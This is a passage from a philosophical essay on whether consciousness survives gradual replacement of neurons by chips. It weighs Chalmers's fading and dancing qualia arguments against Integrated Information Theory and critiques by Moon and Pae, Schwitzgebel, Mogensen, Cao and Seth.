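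Cerullo also says that the subject would be aware of the fading but unable to act on it or report it. Searle had described the same kind of silent patient, and Chalmers had already ruled that case out.

Cerullo's last point is that IIT is "especially vulnerable" because one of its axioms is the unity of experience. He argues that fading and dancing qualia would allow that unity to break at any arbitrary point. But the integration axiom concerns each experience on its own, and an experience can be unified in this sense even if it is faint or ends abruptly. Tononi and Koch themselves predict a sudden break. If traffic through the 200 million fibres that join the brain's hemispheres fell gradually, they expect that at some point one experience would split into two, each a whole. Cerullo also complains elsewhere in his article that the axiom confuses integration with what phenomenologists, philosophers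 who study the structure of experience, call unity, so he should not hold IIT to the phenomenologists' meaning here.

Fading separates a person's experience from their judgments about it. None of IIT's axioms forbids this separation, but Moon and Pae think it is a serious enough problem by itself.

### Avoiding the consequence or accepting it

Moon and Pae's version of the thought experiment uses Mary instead of Joe. Silicon chips replace the neurons responsible for her experience of a ripe tomato's vivid red, and the colour fades, but she still believes that she sees it. Moon and Pae argue that IIT's proponents have to allow for such cases because, under IIT, systems that function identically can have different experiences. That leaves proponents with two replies, which Moon and Pae call dodging the bullet and biting the bullet.

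If defenders of IIT say that Mary would notice the change, they have to explain how she could, which her unchanged functioning rules out, as it did for Searle's patient. If they accept that she would not notice, they have to reject the strong intuition that a rational and healthy person would be aware of so large a change in her own experience. Moon and Pae say that IIT cannot justify rejecting that intuition, because the theory is too untested to overrule common sense on scientific grounds and is itself built on intuitions.

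A proponent has a third reply, which Moon and Pae dismiss too quickly: to deny that Mary's red would fade. They rule this out by citing an unconscious system that Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, designed to do the same job as a conscious one. But that system is a feed-forward network that matches only the conscious system's inputs and outputs. The later tollbooth circuits, and the similar examples that *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites, match more closely, but none replaces each unit with a chip while keeping all the connections, as Mary's surgeon does. So a proponent can say that Mary may well go on seeing red.

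A proponent of IIT cannot give that reply about Shanahan's patient, whose neurons are all eventually replaced by software. Only the two replies that Moon and Pae describe remain. The first requires a belief with no physical basis, so the proponent has to accept that the patient's experience disappears without the patient noticing.

Moon and Pae wrote in 2018 that no one had managed to apply the full version of IIT to brain data. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues reported in *Integrated information theory* (2026) that researchers had still not calculated Φ for any real physical system. This is a good reason not to abandon a firm intuition just because IIT conflicts with it. But it doesn't justify thinking that IIT is false, because no one has checked the intuition against a brain full of chips either.

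### Which intuitions count

The charge that IIT's proponents pick and choose among intuitions comes from an earlier dispute. Tononi had accepted that a large flat grid of XOR gates, simple components that switch on when exactly one of their two inputs is on, would be conscious, saying that science often overturns common sense. But he also counted it in IIT's favour that the theory denies consciousness to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum is unconscious. It might have a rich consciousness that a surgeon could destroy without the rest of the brain detecting the loss. On this argument, Tononi cannot reject common sense about the grid and then use common sense about the cerebellum to support IIT.

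This seems fair, because both judgments are about systems that no one can experience from the inside. Tononi does have some evidence about the cerebellum, since patients who lose most of it do not complain of diminished consciousness. But this shows only that the cerebellum contributes little to the experience those patients can talk about, which Aaronson had already granted.

Moon and Pae extend this criticism to IIT's foundations. They argue that calling a claim self-evident is just another way of accepting it as an intuition, so IIT's proponents are accepting some intuitions as axioms while dismissing others as common sense.

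This argument is less fair when applied to the grid. The axioms are about the thinker's own experience, while the belief that a grid is unconscious is about something whose experience, if it has any, is hidden from the thinker. Albantakis and colleagues also defend the first axiom by pointing out that doubting that one has experience is itself an experience, and nobody has a comparable argument that a grid of logic gates feels nothing.

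Some of the other axioms are easier to doubt. Marshall and colleagues call every one of them irrefutable. Tononi and Koch more cautiously called the axioms assumptions about our own experience and left open whether the list is valid or complete. Barrett and colleagues, who set out to correct misunderstandings of IIT, call exclusion a reasonable assumption that is not obvious from introspection. Someone who relies on a reasonable assumption about experience can't dismiss other people's reasonable assumptions just because they are intuitive.

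The intuition about Mary is also much closer to the axioms than the intuition about the grid. It concerns how well a person can judge her own experience, and IIT's proponents depend on that same ability when they reflect on their experience and report what every experience must be like. They could say that introspection works in a normal brain and fails in a replaced one. That is consistent, but they would owe an account of why their own introspection deserves trust. (Moon and Pae go on to argue that IIT undermines the certainty it starts from, which is a separate charge.)

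Moon and Pae's reply to a reviewer creates a problem for their own argument. The reviewer suggested that the axioms differ from ordinary intuitions because each of us can check them directly in the first person. Moon and Pae replied that a growing number of studies cast doubt on introspection. If introspection is unreliable, the axioms are doubtful, but Mary's mistake is also easier to believe. They could say that everyday errors of introspection are far smaller than hers, and Chalmers would agree, but then introspection must be fairly reliable.

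As a remedy, they proposed adding a requirement to IIT that nothing should count as a conscious experience unless the subject's own judgment can access it. They suggested that a theory revised this way would deserve the name "IIT 4.0", though the version that Albantakis and colleagues later published under that name has no such requirement. The change would stop IIT from counting the grid of gates as conscious, since the grid cannot judge anything. But it could not restore Mary's lost experience of red, because an extra requirement can only shorten the list of things that IIT counts as conscious. To restore that experience, IIT's proponents would have to accept that the right kind of functioning is enough for experience, which they reject.

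## Why the theory's proponents accept that experience can vanish while reports continue

IIT's proponents deny that the right kind of functioning is enough for experience. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) distinguish what a system does, such as speaking, planning and pressing buttons, from what it is, meaning how its physical parts affect one another. They argue that experience belongs to what a system is. Two systems could therefore do all the same things while only one experienced anything. Moon and Pae call this biting the bullet, but Albantakis and Tononi present it as an ordinary result of the theory.

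Albantakis and Tononi would regard a silicon brain as conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. The disagreement is therefore about replacements, such as Shanahan's, that keep the behaviour but change the causal structure.

### Existing for oneself

Albantakis and Tononi describe a person looking at a screen that is blank except for a single dot. She can find the dot and fix her eyes on it, and a camera with some simple software can do the same. But she also experiences an extended space made up of large and small places, some of which touch or contain others. Albantakis and Tononi say we cannot assume that the camera has anything like this experience if nothing inside it could account for so much structure.

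The example is persuasive mainly because the camera does so little. It cannot describe the screen or remember it later, and a functionalist would also deny that it experiences space as a person does. So the example separates experience from one simple task, not from the whole functional organization that Chalmers's surgeon preserves.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, Tononi's co-author, tries to separate experience from function using the opposite case, in which experience continues without function. In a talk called *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, Koch (2018) describes floating for two hours in a dark, silent tank of warm salt water. He lost his sense of his body, then of time, and finally had no thoughts at all. He says that he was conscious throughout and that no function or information processing was going on.

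That last claim is hard to accept, because his brain was still active and would have responded to a knock at any moment. Chalmers ties experience to how the neurons are disposed to respond, so his view allows for a conscious person who is doing nothing. The tank case is also the reverse of the replacement case, in which the patient would behave normally without experiencing anything.

Koch explained "being" most clearly in a 2025 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. In his account, a person in deep, dreamless sleep exists for her bed partner, who can see her body, but does not exist for herself until she starts to dream. A cup exists only for others. In these terms, a patient who lost her experience during replacement would still exist for her family and doctors, but no longer for herself.

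### Why reports are only evidence

For Albantakis and colleagues, experience is what we know directly, and we infer the physical world, including other people's behaviour, from regularities in that experience. IIT's proponents do not introduce consciousness to explain behaviour, so they can accept that it could vanish while behaviour and reports continue. Someone who thinks of consciousness as whatever produces intelligent behaviour, or whatever lets people talk about their inner lives, will find this contradictory. Albantakis and Tononi complain that scientists have let "surrogate phenomena" such as reportability take the place of the experience they set out to explain.

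Tononi and Koch take no position on what experience is for. They compare it to mass and charge, which physicists describe without asking about their function. Experience still has effects on this view, since the theory identifies it with a system's power over its own states. A report is evidence of experience in the way a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature, so it can be excellent evidence in ordinary conditions but worthless in strange ones.

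The theory's list of requirements for experience also does not include reports. Albantakis and colleagues consider ten further properties that might belong to every experience, including space, time, a sense of self and will. They reject each one because they can conceive of an experience without it, and they add that people reach such experiences through dreams, meditation or drugs. The ability to report or judge one's experience is not among the ten, but they would presumably reject it for the same reason. They therefore disagree with Moon and Pae, who wanted the theory to count only experiences that the subject's own judgment can access.

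Even so, the test shows only that experience can occur without reports. To conclude that reports can occur without experience, proponents must also hold that the theory's physical requirements are necessary for experience and that the hardware itself must meet them. If an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, and the computer that replaces the neurons contains only tiny structures, then the computer lacks the original experience whatever it reports. That conclusion is only as secure as the step from the theory's axioms to its postulates.

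### From healthy adults to machines

Nobody can check the theory's prediction about a replaced brain by asking the patient, so proponents want to test the theory on other cases first. Tononi and Koch propose that each of us start with our own case, checking whether integrated information collapses during general anaesthesia, a seizure or dreamless sleep, and whether it returns in dreams. Researchers would then test other healthy people, followed by monkeys that have learned to give reports like ours. If the theory did well in these tests, they would apply it to newborn babies, patients with a small island of working brain tissue, and computer simulations. Tononi and Koch compare this last stage to the way physicists inferred black holes from general relativity before anyone had observed one.

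Under this plan, scientists use reports to test the theory and may later use the theory to overrule a report. This is legitimate. People could calibrate a thermometer against what feels hot and cold, and then trust it over their hands when a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature.

Healthy adults do not provide a good test between IIT and functionalism. Under anaesthesia, both integration in the brain and the way neurons respond to one another break down, so a functionalist would also expect experience to disappear. The same is true of seizures and dreamless sleep. Someone who thinks organizational invariance is three times as likely as IIT should still think so after seeing what happens under anaesthesia, if both views led them to expect it equally.

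Marshall and colleagues argue that IIT deserves more credit than this because it predicted that consciousness requires a brain to be both integrated and capable of many different states. Tests using the perturbational complexity index, a measure of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, later bore this out. This is a real success for IIT over theories that did not make this prediction. But Chalmers's principle is only that isomorphs share their experiences, so he could accept that consciousness requires an integrated and varied organization and still hold that a silicon copy of it would be conscious.

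Even one of the theory's boldest predictions doesn't distinguish it from Chalmers's view. Tononi and Koch expect that a cortex in which nearly all the neurons are silent could still support experience, as long as the neurons could fire. If a drug disabled the same neurons, they would be just as silent but would stop contributing to experience. Anyone who ties consciousness to neural activity should find this very surprising, but Chalmers should not, because his definition of functional organization includes how each neuron would respond to other inputs, and the drug changes that.

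The comparison with black holes therefore overstates the support for IIT. Before physicists trusted general relativity about black holes, they had tested it during the 1919 solar eclipse, where its prediction differed from Newton's. Koch, speaking to Carroll, compares the recent adversarial experiment between IIT and global neuronal workspace theory to that eclipse test, but he says the disputed prediction was about which part of the cortex supports experience. A test of IIT against organizational invariance would have to change the causal structure while keeping the functional organization, and the subject's report would then be the same whichever view was right.

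Proponents can appeal to what IIT might explain. Tononi and Koch ask for explanatory as well as predictive success before anyone extends the theory, and Koch stresses that IIT is meant to explain why space feels extended and why time seems to flow. If it explained such things in detail and functional theories could not, that would be a good reason to prefer it, even for cases no one can check. The strength of this reason depends on whether functionalists could use the same explanation. They might, for example, point out that a silicon isomorph keeps the grid of connections that IIT uses to explain the feeling of space.

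### Why reports are trustworthy in evolved creatures

If experience can vanish while behaviour stays the same, proponents need a reason to trust the reports of the people on whom they test the theory. In The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, Koch infers that other people have experiences because they are so similar to him, and says that the inference becomes harder as species become more alien. Tononi and Koch give a second reason, which is that behaviour offers "a good first guess" about whether consciousness is present in people and other organisms that evolved by natural selection.

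IIT's proponents think natural selection favours integrated brains because the world has a complicated causal structure that unfolds over many timescales. An integrated brain can match that structure better than a collection of modules that share little information. Selection favours these brains for their efficiency rather than for experience as such, but according to IIT they also have a lot of experience.

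The evidence comes from simulated creatures called animats. Koch describes the procedure in his 2018 talk:

1. The researchers give simple creatures sensors, motors and a random genome that determines how their brains are wired.
2. They send thousands of these creatures through a maze and keep the ten that perform best.
3. They make random changes to the winners' genomes to produce the next generation, and send that through the maze.
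4. They repeat this for 60,000 generations, and test the animats on randomly generated mazes that differ from the ones they evolved in.

The researchers scored each animat by how quickly it got through the maze, measured against a hand-designed creature that always took the fastest route. Tononi and Koch report that integrated information rose steadily with adaptation. In the talk, Koch is more careful and relates adaptation to the *minimal* amount of integrated information. One of the papers behind the claim, by Joshi, Tononi and Koch, has the same qualification in its title, *The minimal complexity of adapting agents increases with fitness*. This means that an animat that was good at mazes had at least a certain amount of integrated information, but a clumsy one might have had just as much.

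Proponents need skilled behaviour to require a minimum amount of integration. If it does, observers can infer integration from skill, though they cannot infer its absence from clumsiness. Marshall and colleagues also give a reason to think that evolutionary pressure makes function and experience go together in humans. They cite a 2014 study, by Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, of animats in environments of increasing complexity.

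But the minimum presumably depends on evolution having to be economical, since a feed-forward network with enough units could produce the same behaviour without any integration. A brain has to fit into a skull and be fed, whereas an engineer can use as many parts as the budget allows. This is why Koch expects intelligence and consciousness to rise together from jellyfish to bees to dogs to people, but expects machines to become intelligent without becoming conscious. He expects the reverse in large networks of lab-grown brain tissue, which might be conscious despite having no way to act.

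The animats give less support to human reports than proponents need. They never reported anything, and getting through a maze is very different from describing a headache correctly. A high level of integration might show that a creature experiences something, but not that its reports about that experience are accurate. The simulations also show that experience accompanies adaptation only if one already accepts that integration amounts to experience. Koch says that selection maximizes "the amount of consciousness these simulated creatures have", but by his own theory they have none, because they exist only as software on a conventional computer. The calculated values are the amounts of consciousness that physical networks with the same wiring would have.

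So the argument from evolution makes IIT consistent with trusting ordinary people. It gives no independent reason to believe the theory.

### What proponents would say about the patient

Tononi, Koch and Albantakis write mostly about complete machines rather than people whose neurons are being replaced, so readers have to infer their reply to the replacement argument from their general statements about machines.

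Tononi and Koch write in a note that neuromorphic hardware might one day approximate our level of consciousness, so a patient whose chips preserve the brain's causal structure should remain conscious. In the interview with Carroll, Koch imagines someone recording his brain's connections and simulating them on a conventional computer in the cloud. He calls the simulation "a deep fake" that could imitate him perfectly, including his accent, but would feel nothing.

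Koch uses the same phrase about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. He says they talk about feelings because they learned from novels, which are full of feelings. The reports of a patient whose neurons had been replaced would need a different explanation, because she has not learned to imitate anyone. Her computer calculates what her neurons would have done, and those neurons belonged to a conscious person. Her reports would therefore still be connected to real experience, but it would be past experience, somewhat as a recording of someone in pain can outlast the pain. The comparison is imperfect because she can answer new questions, unlike a recording.

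This reply also addresses Moon and Pae's objection, which raised the question of why proponents should trust their own introspection and not the patient's. They can say that their brains evolved under conditions in which skilled behaviour and integration go together, while an engineer built the patient's computer and was free to separate the two. This distinction is principled, but it will not persuade a functionalist, who thinks that the patient still resembles other people in the only respect that matters.

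Albantakis and Tononi also believe that complex behaviour "becomes meaningless if it is not performed by a conscious being". When the operation is over, then, the patient's complaints about her headache would be words that nobody means, as in Pylyshyn's argument against Searle, rather than expressions of a false belief. This makes the end of the series easier to accept, but it doesn't address the case of Joe at the basketball game. Joe is still conscious, so he can be wrong about his experience, and the proponents' general statements don't specify how badly wrong he could be.

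Tononi and Koch's view of the clerk who takes over the work of every neuron is easier to reconstruct. They point out that a Turing machine, whose moving head reads and writes symbols on a very long tape, could do the work of any digital computer. They say the causal power would then lie in the head, which follows one of a few instructions at a time. Chalmers's clerk works in much the same way, so by their reasoning the causal power would lie with the clerk, not with the process to which Chalmers ascribes the experiences.

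### When a theory may overrule intuition

Many people will feel that this is the wrong answer about the patient. Tononi wrote in a 2014 letter to Aaronson that a theory of consciousness must account for well-established facts, such as that consciousness depends on the cortex and disappears in dreamless sleep, and that "such empirical facts, and not intuitions, should be its primary test". Koch still held this view in 2025, when Carroll asked him about Aaronson's conscious grid of logic gates. Koch said that people once found it ridiculous that the Earth could be a sphere, because anyone on the far side would fall off. He said we can only verify a theory of consciousness in humans, and after that "we have to go where it takes us".

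Aaronson agrees that facts outrank intuitions, but he thinks this rule applies at a later stage of research, once people have agreed on what they mean by "consciousness". Until then, he argues, clear examples have to fix the word's meaning. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, people would replace the thermometer rather than conclude that science had overturned common sense about heat. He takes it as clear, for example, that we are conscious when not anaesthetized, that most other people appear to be conscious, judging by their behaviour, and that rocks and walls are not conscious.

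This objection goes deeper than saying that IIT needs more testing, because more experiments on sleep would not help if the theory measures the wrong thing. But it is stronger against IIT's claim that a grid can be conscious than against its verdict on neuron replacement. Aaronson groups hypothetical AIs with fetuses, coma patients and fish as hard cases that we might need a theory to decide. Replacement gradually turns the patient from one of his clear examples into one of these hard cases. His argument is a good reason to resist any theory that denies experience to someone with a few chips, but a much weaker reason to resist IIT's verdict on a person who runs entirely on a computer.

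Tononi and Koch allow the theory to be extended to remote cases only "in so far as" it has passed its tests on nearer ones, and no one has yet calculated Φ for a real brain. By that standard, they can say only what would happen to the patient if IIT is true. Koch goes further when he calls the uploaded mind a fake, although he also tells Carroll that the theory may be wrong.

### A clash of two paradigms

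In 2025 Tononi, Koch, Albantakis and ten colleagues published *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness? A clash of two paradigms* in *Nature Neuroscience*. Marshall and colleagues, a group that includes four of the same people, also describe the dispute as one between whole approaches to consciousness. They contrast computational functionalism, which says that a system that performs the right computations is conscious, with IIT, which they call a "consciousness-first" theory. They object that functionalism, the dominant view in artificial intelligence, is "strictly an assumption", because intelligent behaviour does not guarantee experience.

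IIT's proponents think mistakes in either direction would be serious. Denying consciousness to machines that had it would create "a new class of sentient slaves", and attributing it to machines that lacked it would direct limited resources to things that cannot suffer or benefit. Patients could also be harmed. If IIT is right, someone who had her brain moved into a conventional computer to survive would lose nearly everything she wanted to preserve, and her family could not tell from her behaviour.

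The charge that functionalism is a bare assumption is fair against someone who infers experience directly from clever behaviour, but not against Chalmers, who argued for his principle by asking what Joe's experience would be like. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* objects more specifically that functionalists have no principled way to decide which input-output functions amount to, say, a global workspace (the brain-wide broadcasting of information that one rival theory identifies with consciousness). Chalmers doesn't have to decide which functions matter, because his surgeon copies the organization of the whole brain, neuron by neuron.

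## Objections to the replacement argument that do not depend on the theory

Someone can reject Chalmers's argument without believing IIT. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a conclusion much like Chalmers's on other grounds, but he thinks that imagining a gradual replacement gives nobody a reason to accept that conclusion. His objection developed out of a critique of a proposal to actually carry out the replacement.

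### Schneider's chip test

In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider worried that people who moved their minds into silicon might lose consciousness without their families noticing. She proposed checking for this during the operation. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe her chip test, which works like this:

1. Surgeons suppress one small part of the brain and let a chip do its work.
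2. The patient introspects, asking herself whether she is as conscious as before or has lost some of her experience.
3. If she notices a loss, she reports it and the surgeons stop. Otherwise they move on to the next part.
4. If the surgeons replace the whole brain and she never notices a loss, the test concludes that chips of this kind can support consciousness.

One failure would not show that silicon is unsuitable, because the engineers might have built a bad chip. Schneider also doubts that silicon will ever match the brain at the finest scale, so she asks only for a coarser match. This gives her patient some chance of noticing a loss, which Chalmers's exact match rules out.

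Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the test has an "audience problem". People who already think a silicon brain would be conscious don't need it, and those who do need it would not believe the patient if she said, after the last replacement, that she was still conscious. Just before that replacement she was physically almost identical, so they have no better reason to believe what she said then, and the same doubt applies to earlier stages. Replacing the neurons slowly doesn't protect against error, since people often come to mistaken beliefs gradually.

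Saying that introspection is infallible does not help either. On some views, a process counts as introspection only if it picks out a real experience. A doubter who holds such a view should ask whether the half-replaced patient is introspecting at all, or only doing whatever the fully replaced patient does when she says she is conscious.

### Whether Joe's mistake is so surprising

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, applies the same criticism to Chalmers. The readers Chalmers wants to persuade begin by doubting Robot's claim to be conscious, but he asks them to assume that Joe, who is halfway along the series, could not be badly wrong about his own experience. Schwitzgebel points out that they could extend their trust in the original person down the series or their distrust of Robot up it, and that the set-up gives them no reason to prefer either.

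Chalmers has a partial answer. If experience fades, Joe is conscious and Robot is not, and Chalmers claims only that rational *conscious* beings judge their own experience fairly well. A reader could therefore distrust Robot and still find it incredible that Joe is mistaken about his own experience.

Schwitzgebel's explanation of how the mistake would come about is harder to answer. He imagines that one part of the brain, an "introspection module", monitors visual experience by querying the visual cortex. The surgeon replaces the visual cortex with silicon and leaves the module alone. Even if the silicon produces no experience of red, it sends back the same signals that the neurons would have sent, so the module detects no change. Schwitzgebel calls this a cartoon of introspection, but a more realistic process would have the same problem, because its input from the replaced region would also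 be unchanged.

Chalmers's evidence that introspection is reliable comes from people whose brains are made entirely of living cells. Someone who thinks that only neurons produce experience also expects those people to introspect reliably, so their success is not evidence about Joe. That leaves Chalmers with only an appeal to simplicity. Schwitzgebel grants that treating everyone in the series alike would be more elegant, but Chalmers's intended readers are people who suspect that nature is inelegant in just this respect.

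Ned Block made a similar criticism in 2023. Chalmers claims that Joe's faculties are undamaged, but Block replies that Joe's condition itself makes introspection unreliable. According to Mogensen, Block also thinks it begs the question to judge whether Joe is healthy by his functional organization alone.

IIT's defenders can use this objection unchanged. It applies whatever the reason for the missing experience, and the external computer in Shanahan's story sends the patient's remaining neurons the same signals that chips would. But the objection only explains why she would not notice if her experience had gone, and gives no reason to think that it had.

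Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest that IIT's proponents might also find a more modest use for the chip test. A brain uploaded in one step might behave normally while relying on feed-forward shortcuts, and replacing it part by part could reveal this. But the procedure only checks whether each part responds correctly to the others, which limits its usefulness. Shanahan's patient, for example, would pass at every stage and still end up running on a conventional computer.

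### Mogensen's appeal to vagueness

Mogensen accepts, for the sake of argument, that a conscious person could not be as wrong as Joe. He denies that the series has to contain anyone like Joe. His reply is meant for people who think that experience is a kind of brain activity, in the way that water is H₂O. Call the original person's vivid experience of the basketball game E, and call the brain-wide pattern of activity that these people identify with it N. The reply then goes as follows:

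1. E is N, and any experience that was definitely different from E would be a different brain-wide pattern of brain activity.
2. The chips do what the neurons did, so the overall pattern never changes. If a patient has any brain activity of the right kind, it is N.
3. It is vague how much of an organ must consist of neurons for its activity to count as brain activity.
4. In the middle of the series, it is therefore indeterminate whether the patient has E, but definite that she has no other experience.
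5. So no one in the series definitely sees pale colours or hears muffled sounds.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the pedestal still holds a bronze, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else.

Experience does not vanish at any particular step either, provided that vague statements can be neither true nor false. Mogensen adds that such statements can be true to different degrees. Suppose, for example, that the acceptable definitions of "brain" differ in the minimum percentage of working parts that must be neurons, and that these minimums are spread evenly from 30% to 70%. A patient with 60% neurons has a brain on three quarters of these definitions, and a patient with 40% has one on a quarter of them. The statement that the patient has E becomes less true as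 the operation goes on, but the colours in E never become paler.

A patient midway through the replacement will still insist that she is definitely conscious. Mogensen thinks this doesn't conflict with anything we know about introspection, because we have no uncontroversial cases of borderline consciousness to generalize from.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find borderline consciousness hard to accept, because it seems that either there must be something it is like to be the patient or there must not. Mogensen answers that evolution led from single cells to human beings by small steps, which makes a sharp boundary difficult to believe in. He also points out that the term "brain activity" is obviously vague, so anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity has a reason to expect borderline cases. Insisting that consciousness is never vague therefore comes close to assuming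 that consciousness is not brain activity.

### If one neuron does make the difference

Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, so they have to say that replacing one particular neuron takes the patient from E to nothing. Mogensen tries to make this easier to accept with an analogy. Someone writes a sentence about a friend's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time until no writing is left. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the sentence is gone. In the same way, whatever carries an experience might decay while the world it presents stays just as vivid until the experience ends.

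This illustrates well how something could degrade without making Joe see pink instead of red, but it does less to make the final step believable. Whether a faint smudge still counts as a sentence is partly up to us and matters little. But if Mogensen is right about the epistemicist's position, the last neuron makes the difference between a rich experience and none.

Mogensen is not persuaded by another defence of sudden loss, which Sebastián and Martínez published in 2024. They imagine that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to the equation

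$$\frac{dH}{dt}=LH+H^3-H^5$$

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. If L falls slightly below −¼, the only stable value of H is zero, and H drops there from about 0.71. A tiny change in the brain would thus extinguish a vivid experience. Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. He adds that H still passes through all the values in between, so this is no exception to Chalmers's rule about continuous magnitudes.

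### Replacing the visual neurons first

Mogensen's reply faces a further difficulty if the surgeon first replaces all the neurons that carry visual information. The patient would presumably still hear the crowd but see nothing, so she would be badly wrong when she said she could see the game.

To avoid this result, Mogensen assumes what he calls neural holism, on which the neurons that carry information about sound produce an experience of sound only as part of a brain-wide pattern of brain activity. The patient then has all of E, has no experience, or is a borderline case, depending on whether the partly silicon pattern still counts as brain activity, but she never loses only her sight. People blinded by damage to the visual cortex are different because their neurons form a brain-wide pattern that lacks visual information. The patient's pattern still includes that information, carried by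 silicon.

In a 2024 working paper, Mogensen calls the need to assume holism the greatest weakness of his reply. In the published article, he explains that critics can reject holism without begging the question against biological theories, but that it is much harder to reject vagueness without doing so.

Even so, Chalmers cannot easily reject neural holism. He accepts, with some caveats, that each part of an experience is conscious only because the whole is, and neural holism follows from this view if one identifies the whole and its parts with patterns of brain activity in the natural way. Critics of holism could instead follow the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who thinks that local activity in visual areas can be enough for visual experience. But the results of such activity might not be available for introspection, so Lamme's theory casts doubt on Chalmers's other assumption, that healthy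 people judge their experience accurately. Mogensen allows that there may be a way to reject holism without this problem.

IIT's proponents also think that every experience is a single whole, but they can't accept this reply's vagueness about whether the patient is conscious. The exclusion postulate requires a conscious system to have definite borders, and φs is an exact number, so whether a patient is conscious can't be indeterminate. Step 2 also fails for them, because experience depends on the cause-effect structure of the hardware, which changes as a conventional computer takes over from the neurons. The patient could then have a different experience from the original one. If the larger complex broke up, the neurons still in her head might form a conscious complex of their own, which is the kind of thing neural holism is meant to rule out.

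### A change in experience and an experience of change

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) raise a separate objection to Chalmers's dancing qualia argument in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*. They consider a man called Bob who has both his original visual cortex and a silicon copy, with a switch between them. CarboBob is the system made up of Bob's body, the rest of his brain and the original cortex, and SiliBob is the same system with the silicon cortex. CarboBob sees an apple as red and SiliBob sees it as blue. They argue that flipping the switch changes the experience, but that it does not follow that either system experiences a change, and that Chalmers confuses the two. They think he makes the confusion tempting when he writes of colours dancing before an "inner eye", as if the rest of the brain were a spectator watching what the visual cortex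 sends it.

They then argue that neither system could notice the switch. To notice it, SiliBob would have to compare the blue apple in front of him with his memory of how it looked a moment ago. But remembering a colour uses some of the same mechanisms as seeing it, and these are now silicon, so he remembers a blue apple. For the same reason, CarboBob remembers a red one.

In a variation that removes the temptation to imagine a spectator, flipping the switch destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. SiliBob would be in exactly the same physical state even if CarboBob had never existed. If experience depends on physical state, as Chalmers thinks it does under the actual laws of nature, nothing in SiliBob's experience can reveal that the apple used to look red.

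The argument about memory is good, but van Heuveln and colleagues go too far when they call Chalmers's reasoning invalid and beyond repair. Chalmers agrees that the person would not notice the change, and he finds this incredible. They agree that it would be incredible if a single person had both experiences, but suggest that there may be two systems with separate experiences. Yet they decline to say how many individuals there are, and Chalmers keeps the replaced circuit small, so it is natural to think that one person is present throughout. That person would be right about the apple's present colour and wrong about how it looked a second earlier. The argument about memory makes this mistake easier to believe, because memories depend on the present state of the brain.

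The appeal to memory offers IIT's defenders less help, since they need to explain experience that fades or disappears. Suppose the silicon cortex made the apple look faint. SiliBob would remember a faint apple and so notice no change, but he would also say, wrongly, that the apple looked vivid now. This mistake does not involve memory, but Schwitzgebel has an explanation that covers it. He compares the switch to a device that turns the light from a red tree green before it reaches the eye. Even a person with excellent eyesight would misjudge the tree's colour, and introspection could fail in the same way if it received misleading signals.

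### Whether anything but a neuron can do a neuron's job

The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that the surgeon can obtain chips that do what neurons do, which the preceding objections all grant. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, summarizes her reasons. The speed of a signal depends on the lengths of a neuron's branches, and small differences in timing can have large effects. The cell's membrane contains tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond in different ways to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes straight through the membrane and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood flow and glial cells affect how the neuron behaves, and many internal changes build up over time before they affect its firing. A chip would have to reproduce all these effects, and probably only another neuron could do so.

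Mogensen cites Cao and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to support the hypothesis that the laws of nature rule out a functional isomorph of a conscious brain that lacks neurons, glia and the like. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) gives related reasons for doubting that computation is enough for consciousness. He suggests that brains may perform functions that digital computers can only approximate. These might involve continuous electromagnetic fields, freely diffusing chemicals, or precise timing. Timing plays no part in Turing's definition of computation, where only the order of the steps matters. Seth also mentions functions, such as metabolism, that necessarily involve particular material properties.

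It is unclear how exact the chips have to be. A neuron does not always respond in the same way to the same input. If a chip's errors were no larger than this variation, the patient might not behave exactly as she would have without the operation, but she would behave in a way she easily could have. Cao's list shows that building even this kind of chip would be enormously difficult. It doesn't show that every detail listed affects what a person says and does, though Schwitzgebel thinks Cao is probably right that silicon substitutes could not preserve everything relevant to behaviour.

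Chalmers can accept all of this, since his principle would then not apply to silicon. Cao's argument is also compatible with the idea behind the principle, because what neurons do may still be what matters for experience, even if nothing else can do it.

### The debate over biological naturalism

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, an engineer could perhaps build them into a machine.

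*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the view. On Type A, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still lack experience because it was made of the wrong material. On Type B, biology matters because it makes possible a kind of information processing that no machine can perform. Only Type B gives a reason to deny that the surgeon's chips could work. A Type A theorist grants that they could, and so has to say what happens to Joe's experience.

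Klatzmann and Doerig think Type B can be tested, but that its supporters have to show that any biological feature they pick is unique to biology and matters for consciousness. They use weather to show how a real difference might not matter. The atmosphere is continuous and chaotic, so a digital computer cannot follow its exact path for long, but the computer can still capture how hurricanes form and move. A digital brain might likewise depart from the original in detail and keep whatever is important for experience.

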